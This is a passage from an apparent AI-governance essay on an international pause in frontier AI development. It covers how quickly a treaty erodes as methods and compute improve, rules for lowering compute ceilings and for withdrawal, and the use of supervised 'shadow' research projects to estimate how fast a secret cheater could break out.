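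In Gan's main example, both countries no longer find the agreement worthwhile after about 19 months. It lasts nearly 32 months if monitoring costs half as much, but only 11 if the response takes two months longer. Committing both countries to the same safety research helps a little, extending the main example to 25 months, because it makes the pause more valuable to each of them. All of these durations are well short of the five years that Plan A's pause is meant to last.

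The drift is worse when both sides have equal compute. A rival six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, so the agreement would need about 2.7 times as much monitoring from the start. This counts against letting China nearly match American compute, as Plan A does, even if equal shares make the deal easier to sign.

Gan's dates are illustrative, and they may be too pessimistic because the model counts overtaking the paused leader as a decisive win. In the same simulation, a rival that cheats from the first day and meets no response for three years still reaches the level of top human experts after the leader does, because the leader is much faster once it restarts. The direction of the drift is more certain than the dates, and a cap on chips would stop the part of the drift that comes from growing compute.

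### Who moves the ceiling

An agreement could respond to drift by tightening its limits, and the MIRI draft allows governments to change its thresholds after it takes effect. If methods kept improving threefold a year, governments would have to lower the draft's limit on training from 10^24 operations to 10^22, the present reporting threshold, in a little over four years to keep the same effect.

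Governments would find it hard to agree on each step. Finke, who studied when governments should relax limits on AI, notes that conditions that track the real danger are usually hard to verify. A ceiling based on breakout time has the same weakness. Breakout time is the right quantity to use, but estimates of it come from disputed models, and a government told to delete a valuable system would have a strong reason to reject them. A cap on chips tracks danger less closely, but inspectors can count chips.

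Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for safe development. A fixed date gives certainty, but companies would also know when to be ready, as Iran did from the expiry dates in its nuclear deal. If developers expect the limits to end, they may spend the last years preparing to race, so breakout time would be shortest just as the agreement came up for renewal. Finke would also let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is roughly the time others need to build a data centre and shorter than any response time in the earlier table of violations.

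Tightening the compute limit might work better if the parties agreed on the rule in advance. They could lower the limit by a set percentage every year unless both governments voted to keep it. A government that wanted to block a reduction would have to persuade the other, whereas it could simply refuse if changes required consensus. The rule would sometimes be stricter than necessary, but the parties wouldn't have to negotiate over every estimate.

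### Measuring what a cheater could do

The longer a pause lasted, the less sure governments would be of how far a secret project could have got. One proposed remedy is a "shadow" project, in which the international authorities run their own small, closely supervised research programme with only as many chips as they think a cheater might have. They could then measure breakout time from its progress instead of modelling it.

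Members of MIRI's technical governance team are undecided about whether the authorities should run a shadow project. It can look like ordinary security practice, in which a company hires people to break into its own systems. It can also look like creating a real danger in pursuit of one that may not exist, because the authorities would be building what the agreement exists to prevent. If international supervision made that safe, governments could develop AI under supervision and would not need a halt. A shadow project would also produce the methods that a cheater most needs, and it would have to keep them secret from the governments that staff it.

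The measurement would be less informative than it sounds. If a cheater's team is no better or worse than the shadow team, each is equally likely to be the faster one, so there is a 50% chance that the cheater would beat the measured time. With several independent shadow teams, the chance that the cheater beats all of them is:

**chance that the cheater is fastest = 1 ÷ (number of shadow teams + 1)**

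Five teams would reduce it to 17%, and reducing it to 5% would take 19. Nobody would want 19 teams working towards superintelligence, even if they were well supervised.

Researchers could get much of the benefit at lower risk by repeating progress that has already happened. They would start from the methods of a few years ago, with a small number of chips, and measure how long they take to reach a level that everyone has since passed. Because they would know which ideas had worked, the time they measure would probably be too short, which errs on the side of caution. Giving similar teams different numbers of chips would also provide the first direct evidence on the exponent, the most important factor in estimating how long a hidden project would need.

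These experiments could not show what happens beyond today's frontier, where automated research might change the pace. To find out, governments would have to decide how close to the ceiling a supervised project may go and agree beforehand which results would stop it.
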